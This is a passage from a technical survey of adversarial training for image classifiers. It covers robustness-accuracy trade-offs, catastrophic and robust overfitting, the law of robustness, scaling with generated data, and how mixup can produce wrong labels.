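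With 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ is 0.03. An attacker with a radius of 0.06 can shift every weak feature's mean from $0.03$ to $-0.03$, its mean in the other class, while barely changing the strong feature. A typical attacked example then looks like a rare clean example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. These rare examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least four fifths of them right. To do so, it has to rely on the weak features over the strong one, and it therefore misclassifies the attacked examples that look the same. Tsipras and colleagues proved that its robust accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

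The argument only works if the attack is strong enough to make one class look like the other. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the shifted inputs are not proper adversarial examples. For instance, in a version of the problem with a single weak feature, the shift can move an input to where the other label is much more probable. Yang and colleagues reply that the two classes in this problem overlap, whereas the classes in image data sets are far apart compared with the usual attack radius.

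Their distance measurements cannot resolve this question, though, because samples from the problem of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 3,072 weak features, as many as a CIFAR image has pixel values, the attack radius is about 0.11, but two samples from opposite classes almost always differ by more than 3 in at least one feature. In high dimensions, finite samples tend to be far apart even when their distributions overlap.

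*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives a better argument against an inherent conflict between robustness and accuracy. The perturbations are too small for people to notice, so people are already both accurate and robust classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, pointing out that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore.

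*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019), published a year earlier by the same group, proposes an explanation for the lost accuracy that doesn't require an inherent conflict. Its example is much like the line and the wave. Most inputs are whole numbers, and each label is the input plus some noise. A few inputs lie slightly to either side of a whole number and have the same target as that number, so the true function is a staircase. Ordinary training, with a penalty on complicated functions, finds a straight line, which is nearly right on most inputs even with few examples. Adversarial training has to put a flat step around every training point. With 40 examples, the resulting staircase predicts poorly elsewhere, but with 25,000 there is a training point on every step, and adversarial training has the lower test error. When the true function is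 flat, adversarial training helps at every sample size.

In 2020 Raghunathan and colleagues showed that extra data can increase test error even when every label is correct. Suppose that the true function is $f(x)=x_1$, that the existing data contain no information about the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that the method picks the smallest weights that fit the data. The weights are then $(0,0)$. Adding the input $(1,1)$ with its correct label, 1, changes them to $(0.5,0.5)$. The first weight improves, but the second gets worse because choosing the smallest weights spreads the effect of the new example to $x_2$, which does not affect the true function. If $x_2$ has more than three times the variance of $x_1$ in the test data, the test error rises.

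If this explanation is right, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and it did on subsets of CIFAR-10. Results on MNIST conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few examples but lowered it on the full data set. Raghunathan and colleagues, who initialised their networks differently, found no loss on the full set.

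Unlabelled images also reduced the drop in clean accuracy caused by adversarial training. In robust self-training, an ordinarily trained network labels extra images, and a second network trains on them with both a clean and an adversarial loss. With 500,000 extra images, Raghunathan and colleagues raised the clean accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 from 84.0% to 89.7% and its robust accuracy from 55.4% to 63.1%, so the earlier networks had not reached the limit of what is possible. With the same images, standard adversarial training still had lower clean accuracy than ordinary training (91.8% compared with 96.4%). Even without extra images, training on the worst of ten small random rotations and shifts of each image did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 95.0% compared with 94.6% for ordinary training.

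Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, think the trade-off is between clean accuracy and perturbation stability, rather than between clean and robust accuracy. Perturbation stability is the share of examples for which the network gives the same answer throughout the ball. An example counts towards robust accuracy only if it meets this condition and the network classifies it correctly, so robust accuracy depends on both stability and clean accuracy. A constant function is perfectly stable, and training to fit the labels reduces that stability.

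When Wu and colleagues widened a 34-layer network and kept the TRADES penalty at $\beta=6$, clean accuracy rose but stability fell steadily. Robust accuracy was slightly higher at five times the basic width than at ten times. They link the fall in stability to a larger local Lipschitz constant and recommend a larger penalty for wider networks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

An adversarially trained network can also appear smooth under the attack used in training without being smooth. Training with FGSM can produce the loss shape described in the third section, which rises and then falls within the radius, so that a single FGSM step jumps over the peak. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named the failure catastrophic overfitting. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with plain FGSM at a radius of 8/255, had 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy against a 50-step PGD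 attack.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked the collapse during training. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The paper also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. A value of 1 means the gradient points the same way throughout the ball, as it does for a linear function. Within one epoch the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at an image no longer indicated which direction would most increase the loss at nearby points.

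Wong and colleagues found that starting FGSM from a random point in the ball prevented the collapse and gave 44% to 46% robust accuracy after about 12 minutes of training. Seven-step PGD took 69 minutes and reached 51%. When they lengthened the FGSM step to twice the ball's radius, the collapse returned. They suspected that the random start helps by exposing the network to more varied perturbations.

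Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea and rejected it. When they restricted PGD training to the corners of the ball, where every pixel changes by the full radius, robust accuracy barely changed (50.6% compared with 50.5%). They attribute the benefit of a random start to shorter perturbations, over which the loss is closer to linear. With early stopping, plain FGSM with the step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for FGSM with a random start. A random start also only delays the failure to a larger radius, since at 10/255 it too ended in 0% robust accuracy.

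The collapse also occurred in a network with only one convolutional layer and four filters, so it doesn't require a deep network. One of the filters had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

### Penalties as a test of cause

Loss of local linearity accompanies the collapse but may not cause it. To test whether it does, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty, GradAlign, equal to one minus the gradient alignment. The penalty depends on the direction of the gradients, not their length, so it discourages bending without discouraging steepness. With it, FGSM training did not collapse at any radius up to 16/255, nor at 24/255 or 32/255, and a run of 200 epochs stayed stable. Clean accuracy matched that of ten-step PGD training, though GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower. These results are good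 evidence that the bending causes the collapse. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reviews other remedies, such as switching to PGD when a collapse begins and switching back once the network has recovered.

In the first table, the gradient penalty, which imposes smoothness without training on attacked images, gave almost the same local constant as adversarial training (28.53 compared with 26.23) but half the robust accuracy. A low local constant was therefore not enough for robustness. One reason may be that robustness depends on the constant relative to the margin. In the separation theorem, a constant of $1/r$ protects an input only because the correct class leads by 2. A network that separates its classes by less needs a lower constant, and the table does not include the margins.

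The local-linearity penalty discourages the loss from departing from its linear approximation within the ball and limits how much that approximation can rise. It kept clean accuracy at 91.44%, but the weaker attack overstated its robustness. Under a stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn, its robust accuracy fell from 22.05% to 14.58%, while that of adversarial training fell only from 43.51% to 42.11%. Yang and colleagues used their own implementation, which may not have achieved the method's best results. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who also considered a curvature penalty, judged that no such substitute had outperformed well-executed adversarial training.

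Penalties alone do not seem to replace the search for a bad perturbation. Zhang, Xing and colleagues compared TRADES with an older method that also penalises differences between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$, but picks $x'$ by adding Gaussian noise instead of searching for it. On CIFAR-10, the noise method had 94.64% clean accuracy and 0.15% robust accuracy, while TRADES with $\beta=6$ had 84.92% and 56.61%.

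## Why robustness learned in training carries over poorly to test data

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the previous section withstood attack on about 93% of its training images but on only 44% of its test images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had reported the same pattern in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Their wide ResNet fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set even under attack, but its test accuracy was about 87% on clean images and only 47% under attack. On MNIST, robust training and test accuracy stayed close.

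### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a wide ResNet, a ten-step PGD attack and a radius of 8/255. They trained for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% while robust training accuracy kept rising. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every data set they tried. The table shows test accuracy in percent under max-norm attacks.

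| Data and radius | Robust, best epoch | Robust, end of training | Clean, best robust epoch | Clean, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

On the three smaller data sets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so anyone who monitored only clean accuracy would have missed the problem. The ImageNet figures come from further training a network that another group had trained and released. Its robust accuracy fluctuated by about nine points near the end of training, so the final figure is approximate.

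In robust overfitting, the network withstands the attack on the training images, but the same attack succeeds on new images. The catastrophic overfitting of FGSM training, by contrast, shows up on the training images too.

### Early stopping and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak. Rice and colleagues chose the best epochs in the table by test accuracy, which slightly inflates the figures. However, when they used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop training a ResNet-18, its robust test accuracy was 53.1%, almost the same as the 53.3% at its best epoch.

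Early stopping also changed the comparison between methods. With the same architecture and attack, plain PGD training reached 57.7% robust accuracy when stopped early, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the recent improvements over PGD training.

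They then tested other common remedies for overfitting on the ResNet-18, each at its best setting. Cutout blanks out a patch of each training image. The last row shows the result of adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier.

| Remedy | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty on the weights | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| L2 penalty on the weights | 53.6 | 44.8 |
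| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Mixup, $\alpha=1.4$ | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Extra images | 59.8 | 52.9 |

None of these methods did better at the end of training than early stopping alone. Weak penalties left the overfitting in place, and strong ones made the network fit too poorly. With extra images, robust accuracy swung widely between epochs instead of declining steadily as it did with the other methods, and stopping at a good epoch gave 59.8%. Lowering the learning rate more gradually only smoothed the robust accuracy curve and lowered its peak. Wider networks had higher robust accuracy both at the peak and at the end of training, but it still fell between those points.

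### Too few examples

One possible cause is that robustness requires more data. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this can happen even with two Gaussian classes. An input of class $y=\pm1$ is $y\theta$ plus independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of its $d$ coordinates. A natural way to learn $\theta$ is to average $y_ix_i$ over $n$ training examples and use the average, $w$, as the weights of a linear classifier.

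Suppose $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$ and every coordinate of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The noise in each coordinate is five times the signal, so a single coordinate is almost useless, but all 10,000 together are very informative. Even with weights from a single training example, the margin on a new input averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600. The classifier therefore misclassifies fewer than one clean input in 10,000.

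A max-norm attack of radius 0.5 reduces the margin by $0.5\|w\|_1$. With one training example, most of $w$ is noise and $\|w\|_1$ is about 41,000, so the attack reduces the margin by about 20,000 and robust accuracy is practically zero. With four examples, the reduction is about 10,800 and robust accuracy is roughly 30%. With ten, the reduction is about 7,500 and robust accuracy exceeds 99%.

The same calculation gives the general rule. When noise dominates the weights, their average absolute size is about $0.8\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the attack removes about $0.8\,\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$ from a margin of about $d$. Robustness therefore requires

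$$n > 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$$

One example is enough for clean accuracy if $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. At that noise level, the number of examples needed for robustness grows like $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better, because with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples the robust error is close to 50%. Errors in the weights mostly cancel out on a clean input, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once.

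A second data model may explain why MNIST is easier. In this model, every input coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$, and linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$ removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs no extra data for robustness. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and adding a rounding step to an MNIST network gave it robustness close to the best at the time for a radius of 0.1.

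The theorem shows that a shortage of data can cause a robust gap, and the benefit of extra images suggests that it does so on CIFAR-10. But the shortage does not explain why robust test accuracy falls during training. The training set is the same at epoch 200 as at epoch 100, so the network must be learning something harmful in between.

### Labels that no longer fit

Robustness may carry over poorly to test data because the network fits noise in the training labels. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) point out in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that perturbing an image can change which label is right, while adversarial training keeps the label of the clean image. If a perturbed image of a cat looks 30% like a dog, the network is still trained to call it a cat with full confidence. This mismatch acts like label noise, which a network may be able to fit only by memorising individual images.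 Adjusting the labels automatically, as they propose, consistently improved results across several models and data sets.

Memorising wrong labels seems to harm robustness. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) trained networks on a simplified two-class version of MNIST with some wrong labels. The more wrong labels a network had fitted, the more vulnerable it was to attack, and most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training points of the opposite class. Stopping training early prevented much of the memorisation and reduced the vulnerability. Each memorised error may create a small region where the network predicts the wrong class. Clean test images would rarely fall in such a region, but an attacker could perturb them into one, which would explain how robust accuracy can fall while clean accuracy holds steady.

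There is also direct evidence that perturbations of the usual size can change the right label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which a radius-8/255 attack fooled their best network. Based on answers from three people and GPT-4, they judged that 727 of these images no longer clearly showed the labelled class, and that some of the 727 clearly showed a different one. But attacks on very robust networks tend to be more visible to people, so the share may be lower for networks with ordinary adversarial training.

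### An unstable training objective

A different explanation concerns how sensitive training is to individual examples. Imagine two training runs on data sets that differ in a single example. If the two networks always end up with nearly the same loss on any input, the average gap between training and test loss must be small. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, used this idea to bound the robust gap. For a loss that is convex in the weights, after $T$ steps of size $\alpha$ on $n$ examples, the expected gap in robust loss is at most

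$$\frac{2L^2}{n}\,\alpha T+2LL_z\varepsilon\,\alpha T$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $L_z$ limits how fast the gradient with respect to the weights changes with the input. The first term is the known bound for ordinary training, and it shrinks as the number of training examples $n$ grows. The second term comes from the attack and does not contain $n$, so more data does not reduce it. If $L$ and $L_z$ were both 1, then with 50,000 examples and an attack radius of 8/255, the first term would be $0.00004\,\alpha T$ and the second would be $0.063\,\alpha T$.

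The second term arises because the worst perturbation depends on the current weights. Two networks with nearly identical weights may have quite different worst perturbations of the same image, and their gradients can differ by as much as $2L_z\varepsilon$ as a result. This can widen the gap between the weights of the two runs at every step, including steps on examples that both data sets share.

Longer training reduces the training loss but raises the bound on the generalisation gap, so the sum of the two is smallest after a finite number of steps, which is an argument for early stopping. Weight averaging, which uses the average of the weights over the whole run, halves the bound on the gap and leaves the bound on training error essentially unchanged.

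In Xiao and colleagues' experiments with a constant learning rate, robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fell faster at larger perturbation radii. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) extended the bound to training split among several computers. In its logistic regression experiments, the generalisation gap also grew with the radius and the number of steps. However, larger perturbations should also create more label noise, so the effect of the radius is consistent with both explanations.

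The bound may also be too pessimistic. In *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) analysed how the worst perturbation changes with the weights. For a linear classifier under a Euclidean attack, the perturbation turns gradually with the weight vector, so the gradient does not jump unless the weights pass through zero. Under a max-norm attack, the perturbation of a coordinate jumps from $-\varepsilon$ to $+\varepsilon$ when its weight changes sign. If these jumps cause robust overfitting, Euclidean attacks should produce less of it. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.7 points under Euclidean training and 8.2 under max-norm training. On ImageNet, though, it fell more under Euclidean training (31.8 points) than under max-norm training (22.8). Attack radii in different norms are also hard to compare.

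Kanai and colleagues' analysis also suggests that making the loss flatter with respect to the input can make its gradient change faster with respect to the weights. The smoothness that adversarial training is meant to produce may therefore make training less stable.

### The law of robustness

Noisy labels also affect how large a network has to be. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes far more parameters than fitting them at all. Let $\nu^2$ be the variance of the label noise, and suppose that a function with $p$ parameters has a mean squared training error of at most $\nu^2-\Delta$. It has then fitted some of the noise. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its global Lipschitz constant $K$ is at least

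$$\frac{\Delta}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Suppose we have 50,000 examples in $d = 100$ dimensions, and we ignore the factor $\Delta/\nu$. With 50,000 parameters, about enough to fit the labels, $K$ is at least 10. Lowering this bound to 1 takes 5 million parameters, $d$ times as many.

The proof relies on the fact that, for many distributions in high dimension $d$, a function with a small Lipschitz constant $K$ has nearly the same value at almost all inputs. The chance that one such function matches $n$ random labels of $\pm1$ is then at most about $e^{-nd/K^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to match the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/K^2$.

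The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The function changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not extremely large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that smooth functions stay close to their average. Gaussian inputs and inputs spread evenly over a sphere have it, and mixtures of such distributions are also allowed.
- The labels contain noise, and the function fits the training data more closely than the noise level.

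Later work relaxes the second assumption. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves the law at the same strength for some distributions with heavier tails, but only if the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times the number of examples. For larger networks the guarantee is weaker, showing only that a smooth fit needs at least about $n\sqrt d$ parameters, instead of $nd$. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves two versions for arbitrary inputs in a bounded region, one without the factor $d$ and another in which $K$ grows like $n^{1/d}$ whatever the number of parameters.

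Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real networks in what they call a highly speculative exercise. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and if these effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, the law suggests at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

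But even a network of the required size may not be robust on new data. Bubeck and Sellke show that about $nd$ parameters are enough by constructing a function that is zero except for a smooth bump around each training point. If the inputs are spread over a high-dimensional sphere, this function fits the training set smoothly but returns zero for almost every new input, because almost all new inputs fall outside the bumps. The law also doesn't apply to a network that stops training before it fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite the success of early stopping as support.

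### From fitted noise to a robust gap

Bubeck and Sellke left the link between their law and robust test performance as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, give a partial answer for squared loss and Euclidean attacks. No function can predict label noise, so the robust test loss is at least $\nu^2$. If the clean training loss is $R$, an attack of radius $\varepsilon$ can raise the training loss to at most $(\sqrt R+K\varepsilon)^2$. The robust gap is therefore at least

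$$\nu^2-\left(\sqrt R+K\varepsilon\right)^2$$

Suppose the noise variance is 0.25, the training loss is 0.01, $K$ is 1 and the radius is 0.1. The robust training loss is then at most 0.04, so the gap is at least 0.21. At $K=4$ the guaranteed gap disappears, because such a steep function may also do badly on attacked training inputs. Once a function has fitted the noise, making it smoother therefore cannot close the gap and only lowers the loss on the attacked training data.

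However, most of this gap exists even without attacks, because the clean test loss is also at least 0.25, which makes the clean gap at least 0.24. The result therefore does not explain why the robust gap on CIFAR-10 is so much larger than the clean one.

More and colleagues also asked whether the robust loss changes how steep a function must be to fit the noise. The required $K$ still grew like $n^{1/d}$ when they considered all Lipschitz functions. This growth is very slow. For 14 million examples in 40 dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.5. When they considered only functions with a small robust loss, the bound depended on the radius. At a fixed radius, it levels off as the data set grows, and in the example above it approaches 4. None of these bounds involves the number of parameters, so they do not show how large a robust network has to be.

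### Generated data, weight averaging and scale

Extra data has raised robust test accuracy more than any other remedy above, and image generators can supply it in almost unlimited amounts. Bartoldson and colleagues trained wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. The networks saw almost every image only once. Training used the TRADES loss and a running average of the weights. The test loss closely followed a scaling law of the form

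$$\frac{A}{N^a}+\frac{B}{D^b}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. More parameters shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but $E$ remains however large both become. $B$ and $E$ are smaller when the generated images resemble real ones more closely. With good images, the most efficient use of extra compute is to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate.

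According to the scaling law, the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. With the same budget, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the older network of 267 million. These figures are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at a radius of 8/255. The best network in the study trained on 500 million images and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was the highest reported for this setting when it was published in 2024, up from 71.07%. Another network reached 71.7% after training only on generated images.

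The best network made about 240,000 weight updates, roughly three times as many as in Rice and colleagues' experiment. If the part of the stability bound that does not shrink with more data were decisive in practice, such a long run should have reduced robust accuracy. Instead, accuracy kept improving with more new images, which suggests that much of robust overfitting comes from training repeatedly on the same ones. The networks, losses and batch sizes also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repeating images.

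The best network also had only about one parameter per training image, far fewer than the law of robustness requires for a smooth fit to noisy labels. This does not contradict the law, because a network trained on most images only once has little opportunity to memorise their noise.

Further scaling may have limited benefits. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited compute. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with more than $10^{21}$ for their best network. These figures are rough because they rely on a huge extrapolation.

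Their study of human performance gave a similar ceiling of 90.46%. To get this figure, they assumed that people would correctly label every attacked image that the network got right, and added the average human score on the rest. The three people tested all belonged to the research team, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. Excluding the 727 images that no longer clearly showed the labelled class raised the estimate for people to 96.46% and the network's accuracy to 79.49%. Part of the apparent shortfall therefore comes from scoring answers against labels that no longer fit the images.

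### When fitting the training set does no harm

A network can fit its training data almost perfectly under attack and still be robust on new data. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved this for a simplified vision transformer with one attention layer and a fixed output layer. The inputs are sets of patches, as in Zou and colleagues' model of mixup. One patch contains a signal of length $\|\mu\|$ that identifies the class, and the rest contain only random noise.

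The result depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is $\|\mu\|$ divided by the typical length of a noise patch. The square of this ratio, multiplied by the number of training examples, must exceed a constant. The attack radius $\tau$, which applies to each patch, must also be small compared with $\|\mu\|$. The robust training loss then becomes almost zero, and the robust test error is at most

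$$\exp\!\left(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|}\right)^2\right)$$

where $C$ is a constant, $d$ is the dimension of a patch and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. A larger radius weakens this guarantee. At half the length of the signal, for example, the exponent is only a quarter of its value without an attack.

At somewhat larger radii, the perturbations prevent the attention layer from learning which patch matters. The layer weights all patches about equally, so the transformer behaves like a linear model. Such a model can still fit the training data without harming generalisation, but it needs a stronger signal or more examples. When the radius is too large compared with the signal, this is no longer guaranteed.

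The theorem is consistent with the robust overfitting seen on CIFAR-10 because it assumes very different conditions. It assumes that every label is correct, so the network has no label noise to memorise. It also requires the dimension of each patch to be much larger than the square of the number of training examples. That square is 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, while a whole image has only 3,072 pixel values.

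## Data on which mixup teaches the wrong function

Adversarial training can make a correct label wrong by moving an input too far. Mixup can also produce wrong labels. If the training set has examples of class A at $x=0$ and $x=2$, and one example of class B at $x=1$, then an even blend of the two A examples lands at $x=1$ with the label $\tfrac12 A+\tfrac12 A=A$, although the training example there is labelled B.

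### Three points on a line

The damage depends on how many blends land near $x=1$. Drawing both members of a pair at random gives nine equally likely ordered pairs. One combines B with itself, which gives a blend at $x=1$ with the label B. Two combine the A examples with each other, and four combine B with an A.

At $\alpha=1$, the A–A blends near $x=1$ are half as dense as the A–B blends, because they spread over a segment twice as long. The A–B blends there are almost pure B, so the average label near $x=1$ is still about two thirds B. With a very large $\alpha$, the A–B blends concentrate at 0.5 and 1.5, and the A–A blends concentrate at $x=1$, where they outnumber the B–B pairs two to one. The average label at $x=1$ therefore becomes two thirds A.

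Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training*, derived the general formula for cross-entropy loss. Their solution is equivalent to

$$h_r(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\tilde y\;\big|\;\|\tilde x-x\|\le r\,\big]$$

which is the average label of all blends that land within a distance $r$ of $x$. The mixup-optimal classifier is the limit of $h_r$ as $r$ shrinks to zero. On a finite training set this limit always gives the right label at every training point, because only the pairs that match a point with itself still count there. But it may do so by jumping. In the three-point example with any $\alpha$ above 1, it is B at $x=1$ and A immediately on either side.

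Neural networks are continuous, so they cannot jump like this. A network of limited steepness behaves more like $h_r$ with a fixed $r$. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that for any such $r$, a large enough $\alpha$ makes $h_r$ misclassify one of the three points. They also trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden units on the three points. The network's probability of class A at $x=1$ was 0.16 at $\alpha=1$, 0.60 at $\alpha=32$ and 0.65 at $\alpha=128$, close to the limit of two thirds. They constructed other data sets on which $\alpha=1$ is enough to cause errors.

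If no training example lies on a segment between an example of another class and any third example, the mixup-optimal classifier fits every training label and is continuous at every training point. With thousands of pixel values per image, hardly any image will lie exactly on such a segment, so what matters in practice is how close the segments come to the training images. A network can fit conflicting labels at two points a distance $D$ apart if its slope can reach about $1/D$.

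The same theory also predicts that mixup can help on some data. If every segment through a point has an end in class $i$, and the point is always nearer to that end, mixup assigns the point to class $i$. The boundary can then run midway between the classes even where they curve. On a two-moons dataset with well-separated crescents, an ERM network learned a nearly straight boundary, while mixup networks learned one that followed the crescents.

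### Collisions in real data

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, had already called this kind of conflict "manifold intrusion". The data manifold is the set of all valid inputs, such as every image that shows a digit. Intrusion occurs when a blend lands on a valid input whose true label differs from the blend's mixed label. No function can then match both labels, so the network underfits. In one of their MNIST examples, a blend of a 1 and a 5 looks like an 8 but is labelled half 1, half 5.

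"MixUp as Locally Linear Out-of-Manifold Regularization" does not count how often mixup teaches the wrong function. Its main evidence is that mixup at its default strength raised the test error on four of eight data sets. The table shows test error in percent. AdaMixUp is the paper's proposed fix.

| Data | ERM | Mixup | AdaMixUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.37 | 6.92 | 6.21 |
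| SVHN | 4.50 | 3.80 | 3.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.53 | 4.24 | 3.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.60 | 21.14 | 20.97 |
| CIFAR-10, a fifth of the images | 7.68 | 7.88 | 6.85 |
| CIFAR-100, a fifth of the images | 28.47 | 29.39 | 26.72 |
| ImageNet, small crops | 53.00 | 54.89 | 49.17 |

Chidambaram and colleagues dispute that collisions caused these losses. They also used a fifth of each data set, and generated one epoch of blends at $\alpha=1024$, which are nearly all midpoints. They then measured the distance from each blend to the training images of every class not in the blend. The smallest distance was 11.4 on MNIST, 17.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100, which is far enough for a deep network to fit both the blend's label and the image's. The distances to test images were slightly larger.

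They also trained a ResNet-18 on each full data set for 50 epochs. With mixup at $\alpha=1024$, its accuracy on the original training images was within 1% of ERM's, although the network saw only about one unmixed image per epoch. This is direct evidence against underfitting on these images. The distances are weaker evidence, because a blend that looks like an 8 can still be far, pixel by pixel, from every 8 in the training set.

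Mixup can require a steeper function than ERM even without any collision. Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2022), in *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality*, considered entire segments between CIFAR-10 images of the same class. If the output has to change by 1 between the closest training images of different classes, the Lipschitz constant must be at least 0.073. Including the segments raises this minimum to 0.11, because some segments pass closer to another class than any training image does.

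Intrusion does the clearest harm in tabular data with few features. *GenLabel* (Sohn, Shang and colleagues, 2022) used 38 public data sets with at most 20 features and more than two classes. It counted a blend as intruding if the nearest training example belonged to neither of the blended classes. Leaving these blends out raised accuracy by more than one percentage point on 24 of the data sets and changed it by at most one point on the other 14. On an artificial problem with two classes, each made up of two circles, mixup was about 34 points less accurate than ERM. This problem has only two dimensions, so a segment across the plane almost always crosses the other class.

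### Training for too long

Mixup can also harm image classifiers that fit their training data well. In *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs, without cropping or flipping the images. Test accuracy under mixup began to fall after about 200 epochs, even though the training loss was still decreasing, whereas test accuracy under ERM did not fall. Mixup remained more accurate than ERM until about epoch 400.

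The same thing happened with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The decline started earlier with fewer training images. It started much later with cropping and flipping, but still appeared when Liu and colleagues trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 for up to 7,000 epochs. The ImageNet experiments described earlier used over a million images, plus crops and flips, so 300 epochs may be well short of the turning point. This may be why mixup benefited from longer training in those experiments.

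One exception was the full SVHN data set, where ERM's test accuracy also fell with long training. Another was CIFAR-10 images with strong added noise, on which the mixup network's accuracy kept rising while its accuracy on ordinary test images fell.

### Noise from mixing correct labels

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to label noise, as Dong and colleagues did for robust overfitting. Let $f$ be the true label function. A blend of $x$ and $x'$ gets a label that is wrong by

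$$Z=\lambda f(x)+(1-\lambda)f(x')-f\big(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x'\big)$$

This is zero for all pairs and all mixing weights only if $f$ is linear, apart from a constant. For $f(x)=x^2$, the error is

$$Z=\lambda(1-\lambda)(x-x')^2$$

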